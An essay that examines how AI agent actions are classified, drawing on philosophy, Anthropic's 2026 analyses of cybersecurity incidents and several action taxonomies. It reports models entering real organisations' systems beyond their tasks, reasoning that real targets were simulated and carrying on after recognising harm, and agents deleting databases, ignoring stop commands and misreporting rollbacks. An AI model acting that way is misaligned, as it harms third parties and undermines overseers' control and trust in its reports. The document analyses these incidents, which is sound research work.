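An action counts as "exceeding the task" only if somebody has set a task with limits. Those limits could come from the wording of the instructions or from what their writer intended. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls these actions "unsanctioned", meaning that they went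 beyond the test's intended scope. By that definition, an agent can exceed its task without breaking any instruction.

An agent can also gain unauthorised access while staying within the wording of its task. In a separate group of incidents, Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic had told them were simulations. The prompts did not limit where the models could look, but the access was unauthorised because the organisations had not agreed to it and Anthropic could not give permission on their behalf.

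### Being wrong about permission

Searle separates two senses of "objective". A statement is epistemically objective if people can establish whether it is true regardless of their attitudes. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" meets this test, but "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" does not. A thing is ontologically objective if it exists independently of anyone's attitudes, as mountains do but pains do not. Money and permissions would not exist if people didn't accept them, but someone can still be wrong about them, for example by denying that a genuine twenty-dollar bill is money.

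Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a mistake. Researchers replayed the record of one incident up to various points and asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to access the company's system. It answered yes in 75% of samples, and in one exchange it gave a probability of 95%. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. This is weak evidence of what it had believed, because the pointed question may have prompted the concession, as may have happened when Lemkin questioned the Replit agent. But whether the model had permission doesn't depend on its answers, and the first answer was wrong because the company had not given permission.

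The philosopher Barry Smith has objected that Searle cannot allow for such errors. *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* sets out the argument that if things have a status because people count them as having it, then whatever people count as authorised is authorised. Searle can answer that people accept rules about types of thing, and that these rules apply even to instances nobody has considered. A banknote that slips behind the printing press is money even if nobody ever sees it, and a forgery is not money even if every shopkeeper takes it. Similarly, if a company requires signed approval for opening its customer database, opening it without approval is unauthorised even if everyone in the office assumes that somebody signed.

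Smith's objection is stronger when people disagree about the rule itself. Suppose staff have opened the database without signatures for years and managers have never complained. The staff may all be breaking the rule, or their practice may have replaced it. The facts about what people accept may not settle which is true, in which case somebody has to decide.

### Bodies that classify conduct

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) summarises a theory of what such decisions are for, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In this theory, a stable social order needs a "classification institution" that sorts all behaviour into punishable and not punishable, in a way that everybody knows and knows that others know. It also needs enforcement, which for most of history has come from ordinary people who criticise or exclude offenders. The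 classification can be informal, but a group with a chief, a council of elders or a court can keep cooperating when its circumstances and members change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer gets a payoff of 4 from growing the crop that the village has agreed on and 5 from growing another while everyone else cooperates. If the neighbours' criticism lowers the farmer's payoff by 2, breaking the agreement yields only 3, which is less than the 4 from keeping it. In general, a sanction of size *v* reduces a payoff of *u* to *u* − *v*, and it deters a breach if *v* is larger than the gain from the breach.

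The neighbours also have to criticise the same things. An institution can get them to do so if nobody does better by criticising according to a private standard while everyone else follows the institution's. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Many different classifications could produce one, so whether a village settles on apples or plums is a convention. But once it has settled on apples, a farmer who picks plums really will face criticism.

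Sarkar and colleagues tested whether an agent built on a language model could find out which institution a community follows. They put the agent in a simulated farming village called Skymeadow, where it could harvest up to five kinds of fruit, and told it to "be a good citizen". At each step, one or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed programs and criticised anyone who didn't follow the village's actual practice.

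One version of the newcomer had an extra component, the normative module, which predicted whether the community and each chieftain would criticise an action. The module learned to give more weight to chieftains whose verdicts matched the community's. The other version had the same language model without the module.

In the first experiment, the villagers ignored the only chieftain, harvested a different fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. With only one other villager, the newcomer with the module wrongly followed the chieftain, more often when there were more kinds of fruit. With five other villagers, it almost never did. The newcomer without the module kept obeying the chieftain much of the time, despite the criticism. The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers all followed the same one. The newcomer with the module harvested the right fruit at least 90% of the time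 in every condition, while the one without it often failed to settle on that fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticise mistakes.

The experiment was simple, with three runs of each condition and villagers who never disagreed with one another. The researchers told the agents that the village did better if everyone harvested the same fruit, but they did not model this benefit, so the results measure conformity, not welfare. A real agent may also have to deal with several communities at once, because the user who gives it a task, the company that trained it and the owner of a computer it reaches may each follow a different authority.

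"Authoritative" here means only that the community follows the institution. In a village that punished honesty, the same module would help an agent learn to lie. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a related practice among researchers who stipulate that certain norms are moral and then call an agent's behaviour moral if it complies with them. This gives coders a clear criterion, but they need another way to find out whether the norms are good.

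### Whether "deceptive" splits into fact and evaluation

Some categories seem to contain an evaluation. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "selfish" thick because they both describe an action and evaluate it, whereas thin words such as "bad" and "wrong" describe little or nothing. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label in 1985, held that the use of a thick concept is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". "Deceptive" looks like a thick term, since calling a report deceptive usually means both that it misleads somebody and that something is wrong with it.

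If a category's description can be separated from its evaluation, coders could record only the description, such as "intentionally causes a false belief", and leave the evaluation to whoever reads their data. Philippa Foot's argument about the word "rude" suggests that the evaluation would follow from the description. Foot held that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and so condemn it. By the same reasoning, anyone who accepts that an agent intentionally caused a false belief would have to condemn the agent for deception.

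A common reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, uses words whose values many people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "lewd". Someone can agree that an act is an overt sexual display without condemning it, so either "lewd" doesn't follow from the description or it follows only in a neutral sense. Deception has similar cases. Friends who plan a surprise party and a security team that sets up a decoy server to trap intruders both intentionally cause false beliefs, but few people would condemn either. Foot's defenders can answer that refusing to use a word doesn't make it inapplicable, just as dried plums are prunes whatever people call them.

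John McDowell went further and doubted that any neutral description covers exactly the acts to which a thick term applies. With such a description, an outsider who didn't understand why people care about deception could apply the word "deceptive" to new cases as well as anyone else, and McDowell thought we should not assume that this is possible. The acts that people call deceptive may have nothing in common that an outsider could see, an idea philosophers call shapelessness.

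An agent that buries one failure deep in a long, accurate report seems as deceptive as one that lies about a backup. The surprise party, a bluff at poker and the decoy server also create false beliefs, but they don't seem to belong in the same category. Someone who values being able to rely on what others tell them can see roughly where to draw the line. A coder who used only the neutral definition would count the surprise party as deception. Requiring a false statement as well would exclude the buried failure.

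Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that people learn such words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new ones, which would be impossible if the examples had no pattern. They argued that if moral differences always depend on differences in ordinary facts, that pattern must be describable in ordinary terms. McDowell's defenders can say that the pattern is real but that people grasp it only through the evaluation.

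Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka tried to separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word's meaning without needing an exact neutral description. On this kind of analysis, "deceptive" could mean "wrong because of some feature of how it affects a person's beliefs", without specifying the feature. This makes McDowell's conclusion less important for the theory of meaning, but a coder still has to make the evaluation to know which acts count as deceptive.

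The expressivist Simon Blackburn accepted that thick terms might be shapeless but denied that this supports realism. The things people find funny may share nothing except that people laugh at them. This is unsurprising if a sense of humour is complicated, and it doesn't require jokes to have a special property that only amused people can detect.

Researchers could test the practical side of the dispute by giving two groups of coders the same unfamiliar cases and the same neutral definition of deception. One group would also get an explanation of why people object to being deceived. If that group matched ordinary users' judgements much better, the result would support McDowell, unless coders with a better neutral definition could do as well without the explanation. Alternatively, a taxonomist could drop the word "deception" and count only false reports, but coders would then miss the agent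 that buried its failure.

### Discovering that an action is wrong

Richard Boyd's moral realism implies that there could be a general category of wrongful AI action to discover. He applied his property-cluster theory to goodness, which he took to be a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, together with whatever makes them support one another. Actions would then be wrong roughly because they damage this cluster, and people could be mistaken about which ones do. For example, research might show that agents' constant flattery does people more lasting damage than their occasional deletions, even if every current taxonomy treats flattery as trivial. Wrongful actions could be alike in what they do to people even if models have no single disposition to perform them, so the training experiments that split misconduct into smaller kinds do not refute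 this view.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's theory with a thought experiment about two communities. One community's use of "wrong" follows the consequences of actions, and the other's follows whether people did their duty. The theory seems to imply that the word refers to different things in the two communities, so they do not really disagree. But if the second community called a harmless breach of a code freeze wrong and the first denied it, they would seem to be disagreeing about the same thing.

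Expressivists hold that moral words primarily express attitudes such as disapproval. On this view, investigators could discover what an agent did, what evidence it had and whom it harmed, but calling the action wrongful would express their disapproval rather than report a further fact. Their verdict need not be arbitrary, since disapproval can be criticised for resting on false beliefs or for being inconsistent with how someone judges similar cases. A well-known problem for expressivists is explaining sentences such as "if an action is wrongful, report it to the developer". A coder can accept this rule without expressing disapproval of any action, so expressivists have to explain what "wrongful" means in it.

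Relativists hold that an action is wrong only by the standards of some community or moral outlook. On this view, investigators can discover that an action is wrong by their company's standards, much as the newcomer in Skymeadow discovered what its neighbours criticised. They cannot discover that it is wrong independently of anyone's standards. Relativism therefore makes it hard to understand reformers who say that their whole community is wrong. A relativist can answer that reformers usually appeal to deeper standards that the community already accepts, though some reformers seem to reject those too.

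The three theories differ most when people agree on all the facts about an incident but still disagree about the label. Boyd would say that at least one side is mistaken about which actions damage human goods. An expressivist would say that the two sides have different attitudes, and a relativist would say that they may be applying different standards. For example, Anthropic gave the same events two different labels within six weeks in 2026.

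### Anthropic's change of verdict

The events took place during security exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents in which models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic judged them closer to a failure of test set-up and operations than to a failure of alignment. In the assessment of 9 September, it added a fourth incident, which it had studied less closely, and withdrew the July judgement. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and called both forms of misalignment.

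| Label | Facts that bear on it | Judgement it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Test set-up failure | Internet access was open, and the prompts denied it | The people who arranged the test should have prevented the harm |
| Mistaken | What the models stated, and whether evidence changed their actions | What it takes for a model to believe something |
| Reckless | What signs of danger the models had, and what they did next | The risk was not worth taking |
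| Misaligned | Whether training produced the behaviour, and whether it recurs | How a model ought to behave when a test goes wrong |

Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called an earlier breach by OpenAI's models "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. But the harm also required the models' behaviour, so the misconfiguration was not the only cause. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, staff had deliberately turned on internet access, and Mythos 5 still acted against real people.

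"Mistaken" fits some of the models better than others. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, so it did not confuse a real company with a simulation. Its mistake, if it made one, was about permission. When researchers reran the model from points in the incident, it acted against the company's system in about 69% of runs. Adding a record that showed a long-established business hardly changed that rate. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. A model that wrongly thought it had permission would behave this way, although Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the reruns.

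Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The share of runs in which it stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If the model had gone ahead because it falsely believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it less likely to do so. However, when researchers told the model unambiguously that a system was on the public internet, it never went ahead with its original plan, which suggests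 that the belief made some difference. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, so even complete records might not settle whether Mythos 5 was mistaken.

Whether an action is reckless depends partly on the same issue. Criminal lawyers often call people reckless if they knowingly take an unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed the risk but did not. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. If it sincerely believed this, it was closer to negligent; otherwise it was reckless.

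Anthropic avoids this problem by defining recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. But a surgeon who continues a difficult operation also fits that definition, and isn't reckless, because the patient's health is worth the risk. The models put strangers' systems at risk to finish an exercise, which few people would think was justified. Calling them "reckless" therefore still involves a value judgement, though an easy one in this case.

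Recklessness also depends on how an agent responds to its situation, not just on what it does. Knoks and Slavkovik separate right actions from fitting responses. Someone who donates to a medical charity because most doctors have brown eyes may do the right thing, but for a bad reason. Similarly, both Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model eventually ended their attacks. Opus 4.7 stopped because the company's system no longer responded, while the research model stopped after it recognised that the company was real and decided it was outside its task. Only the second response counts in a model's favour, and it may have been luck, since the research model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time when researchers reran it from that moment.

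A harmful action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the model may have had benign reasons, and that closer investigation of worrying behaviour has usually turned up innocent explanations. In Anthropic's case, the innocent explanation came first and the investigation weakened it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in a simulated version of the exercise, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. This suggests that the model itself contributed to the outcome. However, whenever models caused severe harm in these runs, they had correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. More training on when to stop also reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5, which averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

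New evidence explains only part of the change of label. In July Anthropic noted that no model was pursuing a goal of its own. In September it again found no goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempts at concealment, but it called the behaviour misaligned. It already knew in July that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking a system after recognising it as real, so for that model at least, Anthropic seems to have adopted a broader standard, under which a model can be misaligned because it pursues its assigned task with too little care for other people. That standard is reasonable, but the transcripts alone could not have shown that it was right.

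Anthropic was judging its own models both times. The UK AI Security Institute, examining an incident of its own, reached a similar diagnosis of "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model would agree that attacking its target was harmful and then attack anyway. Anthropic has also given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR may settle some of the disputed facts, but its labels would become authoritative in Hadfield and Weingast's sense only if developers, testers and the organisations whose systems the models entered all began to act on them.

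## How communities have drawn up lists of actions

Researchers have left good records of how people drew up lists of actions for office messages, nursing and AI agents. From these records we can tell who chose the categories, what material they worked from, what they wanted the list for and what they left out, sometimes on purpose.

### Labelling messages by speech act

In the 1980s Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores developed The Coordinator, a program for sending messages within an organisation. They took its categories from speech-act theory, particularly Searle's version. They did not expect a computer to work out whether "Can you look at this contract?" was a request or a question about someone's schedule, so the sender chose a label such as "request" or "promise" from a short menu. The sender also entered how the message related in time to earlier and expected acts. The program could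 then track who owed what to whom, and warn people when a commitment was about to lapse.

The menu came from a diagram of what Winograd and Flores called the "conversation for action". Its circles stood for the possible states of a conversation, and the lines between them for the speech acts that lead from one state to the next. Flores and colleagues described distinctions such as requesting and promising as simple and universal. They thought people who learned these distinctions would waste less time on conversations that led to no action.

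In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that these categories would bring office workers under tighter control. She drew in part on studies of real conversations, which have found that a speaker's meaning takes shape during the exchange, partly through the hearer's response. For example, "I could look at it on Friday" may become a promise only when a colleague answers "Great, I'll tell the client". If speakers have to choose their intention from a menu in advance, they may be forced to settle something they have not yet decided.

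The rest of the argument is about power. Suchman borrowed an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who studied American teenagers who called themselves "hotrodders". Adults had invented the category "teenager" and decided what to expect of its members, whereas the hotrodders decided for themselves who belonged and how they should drive and dress. Office workers using The Coordinator were more like teenagers than hotrodders, because they had to describe their intentions in somebody else's terms and the program kept a record that others could use to hold them to account. The software's designers reported that it had been most successful where people were already clear about who had authority, which Suchman took to mean that it reproduced an existing order.

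Winograd's reply, *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994), compares the speech-act labels to bookkeeping. Winograd's grandfather ran a small business and kept its money in his pocket, paying suppliers from it and adding what customers paid him. When the business grew, he had to know how much money had come in and for what, and the tax authorities wanted records. If everyone in an office kept accounts in their own way, nobody could reconcile the figures. Winograd thought that an organisation with 10,000 employees needs shared categories of commitments for the same reason.

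Winograd also denied that he and Flores had been trying to account for everything people do in conversation. He thought no theory could do that. In his view, a set of categories gives us "a (but not the) valid theory" of an activity if a structure built on it proves useful. Categories can fail this test, and Winograd reported that the approach had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for organising the work of researchers in a telecommunications laboratory.

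The bookkeeping example supports Suchman's argument more than Winograd allowed. A company's accounts usually record wages as a cost and leave out unpaid overtime. They can be accurate and useful to the owner and the tax office, but an employee who wants to show how much the business depends on unpaid work will find no evidence in them.

Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, also argued in general terms that there is no single measure of how well an organisation is coordinated, because the people in it have different and sometimes conflicting aims. Suchman objected to designers who present managers' concerns as everyone's, which hides other people's concerns, but did not think that categories are oppressive merely because they serve managers.

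By this stage Suchman accepted that general categories exist and are useful. Winograd accepted that explicit labels suit some workplaces better than others, that the people whose work is being represented must help design the representation, and that it is dangerous to think any representation captures everything that matters to them. They still disagreed about what usefulness proves. Winograd thought it validated a set of categories, while Suchman wanted to know who found them useful and who had decided what counted as success. A more specific claim could respect both views, for example that the labels help managers in a manufacturing division keep track of engineering changes. That claim is true or false whoever chose the labels. Making the claim more specific would not have ended the dispute, though, because Suchman regarded The Coordinator's basic assumptions as incompatible with her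 own.

Neither of them had strong evidence about how the software affected its users. Suchman worked from the designers' writings, and several commentators criticised her for not studying the program in use. The field reports she cited found that users took up some features and ignored others. This counts against the claim that the software controlled people effectively. It also counts against the claim that its categories were universal, because people have less reason to ignore labels that match what they already do. But some users may simply have disliked the extra work.

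### Making nurses' work visible

Unlike The Coordinator, the Nursing Interventions Classification was written by the people whose work it describes. A team at the University of Iowa, led by Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek, wanted hospitals to recognise what nurses do. As Bowker, Star and Spasser explain in *Classifying Nursing Work*, hospitals often included the cost of nursing in the room price. When a patient went home, the nurses' notes were the first records the hospital destroyed.

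The original classification contained 336 interventions, arranged in 26 classes and six domains. Each intervention has a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short list of readings. "Cough Enhancement", for example, groups activities that help a patient breathe. The Iowa team drew up a preliminary list, and a network of nursing researchers narrowed it down and checked it through surveys and focus groups. Nurses also tried out the categories at work and suggested new ones, and the team later added more than fifty.

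The designers had to balance three aims. The first was comparability, which requires a term to mean the same thing in every hospital. If "injection" means a needle in one country and a suppository in another, nobody can usefully count the injections given worldwide. The second was visibility, or naming work that earlier records had left out. The third was control, or how far the classification should dictate what nurses do and record rather than leave it to their judgement. No classification can maximise all three. A ward for elderly patients has no use for "Newborn Care", but if every hospital rewrote the list to suit itself, comparisons would become unreliable. As a compromise, the designers wanted hospitals to adopt all the labels and definitions unchanged but allowed modest changes to the activities listed under them.

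Humour was particularly hard to classify. The classification lists it as an intervention and defines it as helping patients to notice, enjoy and express what is funny, which leaves it unclear whether sarcasm counts. Its fifteen activities include finding out what sort of humour a patient likes and how the patient usually responds. Few people doubt that this can be good for patients. But it is not obvious that a nurse who jokes while changing a dressing has performed a second intervention, just as it is not obvious that Anscombe's man at the pump did four things. The joking has no clear beginning or end, so it is hard to say how long it took or what the hospital should charge for it.

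The Iowa team kept humour on its list of nursing actions and left much of its application to common sense. The list would have been tidier without humour, but the records would then have shown nurses only carrying out procedures. Specifying the category exactly would have reduced joking to a protocol, though it would have made hospitals easier to compare.

Nurses had reasons to want such vagueness elsewhere in the list too. Once an intervention has a name and a code, nurses can prove that they performed it, and researchers can study whether it works. But administrators can also see how much time it takes, and may give the parts they consider unskilled to lower-paid staff. The team deliberately left the parts of each intervention loosely specified. Bowker and colleagues admire this as a subtle response to the danger, though it also means that two hospitals can report the same intervention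 when their nurses did rather different things.

The team left some nursing work off the list mainly out of concern for the profession's reputation. Research supported leech therapy as a typical nursing intervention in many parts of the world, but the team left it out of the first edition because critics might associate it with medieval medicine and dismiss the whole project. They added it in the second edition, when they felt more secure. The first two editions also left out administrative work, because the team's more urgent aim was to present nursing as a hands-on clinical discipline.

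The requirement for research evidence was not a fully independent check either. After the team rejected one researcher's proposed intervention for lack of evidence, the researcher planned to publish a paper on the intervention and cite it when resubmitting. "Culture brokerage", mediating between a patient's culture and the medical system, got onto the list after a team member had introduced it to the research literature as something nurses already did.

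Some nurses thought the list didn't describe their profession. William Cody accused the Iowa team of making the language of one school of thought the language of all nursing. The team replied that nursing should move beyond the grand theories of the past instead of debating them. This doesn't answer the objection, because people can abandon those theories and still rely on one of their own. Several people involved in the project noticed that the list was strongest in the designers' own specialties, such as complex physiological care, and weaker in community health and psychological care.

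Such gaps would be hard to prove from hospital data because, as Bowker and colleagues point out, the records contain only what the categories allow nurses to record. The Iowa team also suspected that some nurses chose from the options on the screen instead of searching for the most accurate one. A hospital could therefore find that every recorded action fitted the classification, however much the classification left out. A better check would be for observers to follow nurses through a shift, describe what they saw in ordinary language, and only then look for actions missing from the list.

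### Act-ONOMY and what researchers say agents do

This check is easier for AI agents, because software can store a trace of what an agent did before anyone has chosen categories for it. But in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) based Act-ONOMY, their taxonomy of agent actions, mainly on what researchers had written about agents. They wanted to provide a shared vocabulary for reading traces, because developers can learn little from a success rate about why an agent failed, and different research teams had been inventing their own categories.

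Gao and colleagues used keywords such as "behavior analysis" to choose 35 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and computational linguistics. A language model extracted 780 sentences that described what an agent does. The team set aside seven papers for testing and discarded another eight as irrelevant, which left 565 descriptions from 20 papers.

The researchers took their first codes from Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), an existing theory that divides an agent's actions into external ones, such as using a tool, and internal ones, such as reasoning. They reworded these codes in a standard form with a verb and a noun. A language model then compared each description with the codebook and suggested either an existing code or a new one. Six of the researchers divided the papers among themselves and reviewed the suggestions, and could accept a code, rename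 it, propose a different one or discard the description. They then discussed and reorganised the whole list over several rounds.

| Stage | Actions | Sub-actions | Leaf categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from CoALA | 6 | 17 | 53 |
| Rewording | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| Review of the descriptions | 13 | 13 | 113 |
| Arrangement in three levels | 11 | 60 | 146 |
| Final version | 10 | 46 | 120 |

The cut from 146 leaf categories to 120 came partly from merging duplicates and merging or removing categories that rarely occurred. Everything labelled "Unclassified" was also assigned to a category. The final codebook draws on 158 selected descriptions, little more than one for each leaf category. Some sub-actions have no description because they come only from the theory.

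The ten actions are grounding, retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. Grounding means exchanging information with anything outside the agent, such as a user, a tool or another agent. One of its leaf categories is overriding another agent's decision. Although this category is meant to describe what AI agents do, the description that supports it is about a human clinician who overrides an AI system's choice of treatment.

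A coder using Act-ONOMY would probably classify the command behind the Replit deletion as modifying a digital object, and the false statement about the rollback as communicating the outcome of a task. The codebook has no category for deceiving a user or breaking an instruction. This makes sense for a vocabulary meant to describe ordinary behaviour as well as failures, but someone investigating misconduct would need a different list.

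Gao and colleagues kept "learning" and "reflecting" apart, although the papers often use the words interchangeably. They define learning as a change in an agent's knowledge, procedures or parameters that persists across episodes. An agent reflects when it examines its own work, for example after an error. The distinction is useful because an agent that only reflects may correct a mistake today and repeat it tomorrow. Researchers' loose wording doesn't show that the two processes are the same.

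The trace of a single task may not show whether a change lasted. The line between learning and memory is even less clear. The codebook uses the same phrase, about refining memories as a system encounters new situations, to illustrate one category under learning and another under memory. Two careful coders could therefore put it in different branches of the taxonomy.

Researchers' descriptions are also selective. When Gao and colleagues used a language model to label 3,455 descriptions from 211 papers, reflecting made up 10.8% of them. When they labelled 300 traces from three agents, it made up between 0.8% and 4.7%. Executing was the most common action in the traces of SWE-agent, a software-repair agent, at 29.5%, but it was not among the six most common in the papers. The papers cover many other agents and tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But researchers probably also find an agent's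 reflections more interesting to write about than its routine commands, and, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, a paper may describe what its authors designed an agent to do. An action that is rare in papers could therefore be common in practice, so it was risky to remove categories because they were rare.

### Failure modes and what users could have done

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon based their twelve failure modes on reported incidents. They began with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, searched them for agents and removed duplicates, which left 950. They then excluded cases that involved no agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or did not concern the interaction between an agent and people, which left 695.

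The Carnegie Mellon team, like Gao and colleagues, started from an existing scheme. They used guidelines published in 2019 by Saleema Amershi and others, which divide people's dealings with AI into four stages: initially, during interaction, when wrong and over time. The team dropped "initially" as a separate stage because confusion about what an agent was or could do kept arising in the middle of tasks. Two researchers then wrote short descriptions of what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions into candidate categories. In each of at least sixteen rounds of revision, the wider team discussed the categories and the two researchers coded the incidents again to test the new boundaries.

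The team split "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" according to what users could have done, and two incidents illustrate why. In the first category, an agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. In the second, an agent began deleting a user's email and ignored repeated commands to stop, until the user reached a computer and shut the agent down. Act-ONOMY could describe both as modifying digital objects. The distinction helps designers because the first case calls for a pause before the agent acts and the second for a stop command that works.

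The team also merged categories that described the same breakdown from different perspectives. At one stage, they had a separate category for incidents in which users could not tell what an agent had access to. They merged it into "boundary violation" because in both categories the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated.

A scheme that divides failures by what users could have done is less suited to failures that harm people who never used the agent. In one incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, it could not restore the member's place. The member had no controls over the agent. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest recording who bore the harm as a further dimension. Suchman's question about whom a set of categories serves applies here too, even though these categories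 favour users over managers.

The choice of incidents also influenced the categories. In 453 of the 695 incidents (65%), the agent had low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved in each contribution it made. The team concedes that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories. Its check of records that the search had passed over does little to address this, because those records came from the same two databases, which probably don't contain failures that companies caught and kept private.

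### Whether a negotiated origin matters

How people arrived at a category does not settle whether it marks a real division, though a conventionalist could argue from these histories that lists of actions reflect the people who write them. Winograd and Flores had a theory of language, the Iowa team had a profession to defend, and the Carnegie Mellon team studies how people interact with computers. But leaving leech therapy off a list, and later adding it, did not change what leeches do to a patient.

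The history of a category can still affect how much confidence we should have in it. It matters whether the negotiators would have reached a different result if the facts had been different. The first omission of leech therapy depended on what critics might say, so it is not evidence about nursing. Wang and colleagues rewrote definitions when incidents fell between them, so the resulting boundaries are some evidence about the incidents. Gao and colleagues kept learning and reflecting apart even though the papers did not distinguish them. Their 565 descriptions are therefore poor evidence for that boundary, which has to be justified by showing that some changes in agents last and others don't.

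Evidence of this kind can come long after the negotiation ends. In a failed attempt by SWE-agent to repair a program, Gao and colleagues noticed that the agent wrote that its fix needed testing, noted that it could not run the test, and submitted the fix anyway. They then examined 32 attempts, half of them successful, and found the same pattern in four of the 16 failures and one of the 16 successes. Reflecting also made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed attempts, compared with 2.8% in successful ones.

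The evidence is weak so far. The counts are small, and the share of reflecting over whole attempts was about the same in failures and successes. The team had also already seen reflecting increase near the end of the first failed attempt, so the last three turns were a natural place to look for a difference. But if the result held in a new sample, "reflecting" would help to predict failure, and the fact that six researchers had agreed on its definition would not count against it.

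Some associations that look like discoveries result partly from how the negotiators defined a category. Of the 60 incidents that Wang and colleagues coded as "no timely intervention", 54 (90%) involved agents with high autonomy, compared with 35% of all incidents. Users have fewer chances to step in when an agent works for longer without them, so this association tells us less about the category than it first appears to.

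A more direct test would be to give the same incidents to several teams that had not seen one another's lists. If the teams drew similar boundaries, the incidents would likely explain the agreement, unless the teams had all learned the same theory. A pluralist realist could still say that teams with different boundaries had each found a real division, but the teams would then have to show that their categories predicted something.

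Some categories, though, depend on agreement, as Searle's banknotes do. If everyone in an office treats a message labelled "promise" as binding, choosing the label commits the sender. Similarly, a hospital's rules determine whether humour counts as an intervention that it can charge for, and a vote could settle a disagreement about that. The rules do not determine whether patients who laugh with their nurses recover sooner, so settling that question would need a study of patients.

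The fact that people negotiated a category matters most when objectivity means fair procedure, and it can then count in the category's favour. Practising nurses tried out the Iowa team's interventions and proposed new ones. For Act-ONOMY, six researchers made the decisions, and the people who use agents or lose data to them had no comparable role. That is a minor drawback when engineers use the vocabulary to read traces, but it would be a serious one if a court or an insurer used the same categories to decide who should pay for a deleted database.

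## What agreement between coders shows

Researchers who publish a taxonomy usually support it by having two people label the same material separately and reporting how often they agree. This agreement is easy to measure, but readers can easily overrate it, because coders can agree by luck or because they learned the same rules, and they can also agree on a mistake.

### Cohen's kappa

To calculate Cohen's kappa, let *p*ₒ be the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

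κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The numerator is how much the coders improved on chance, and the denominator is the most they could have improved on it.

Suppose two coders decide which of 100 actions are violations and agree on 92. Kappa then depends heavily on how many violations each coder finds.

| | Each coder marks 5 | Each coder marks 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark a violation | 1 | 46 |
| Only the first coder does | 4 | 4 |
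| Only the second coder does | 4 | 4 |
| Neither does | 91 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

When each coder marks 5 actions, the probability that both mark a given action by chance is 0.05 × 0.05, and the probability that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95. These add up to 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. When each marks 50, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

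A kappa of 0.16 is reasonable for these coders, even though they agreed 92% of the time, because they rarely marked the same actions as violations. Of the nine actions that at least one coder marked, only one was on both lists. An auditor investigating the violations would do almost entirely different work depending on which coder's list they used. By contrast, when each coder marked 50 actions, 46 of the 54 marked actions were on both lists.

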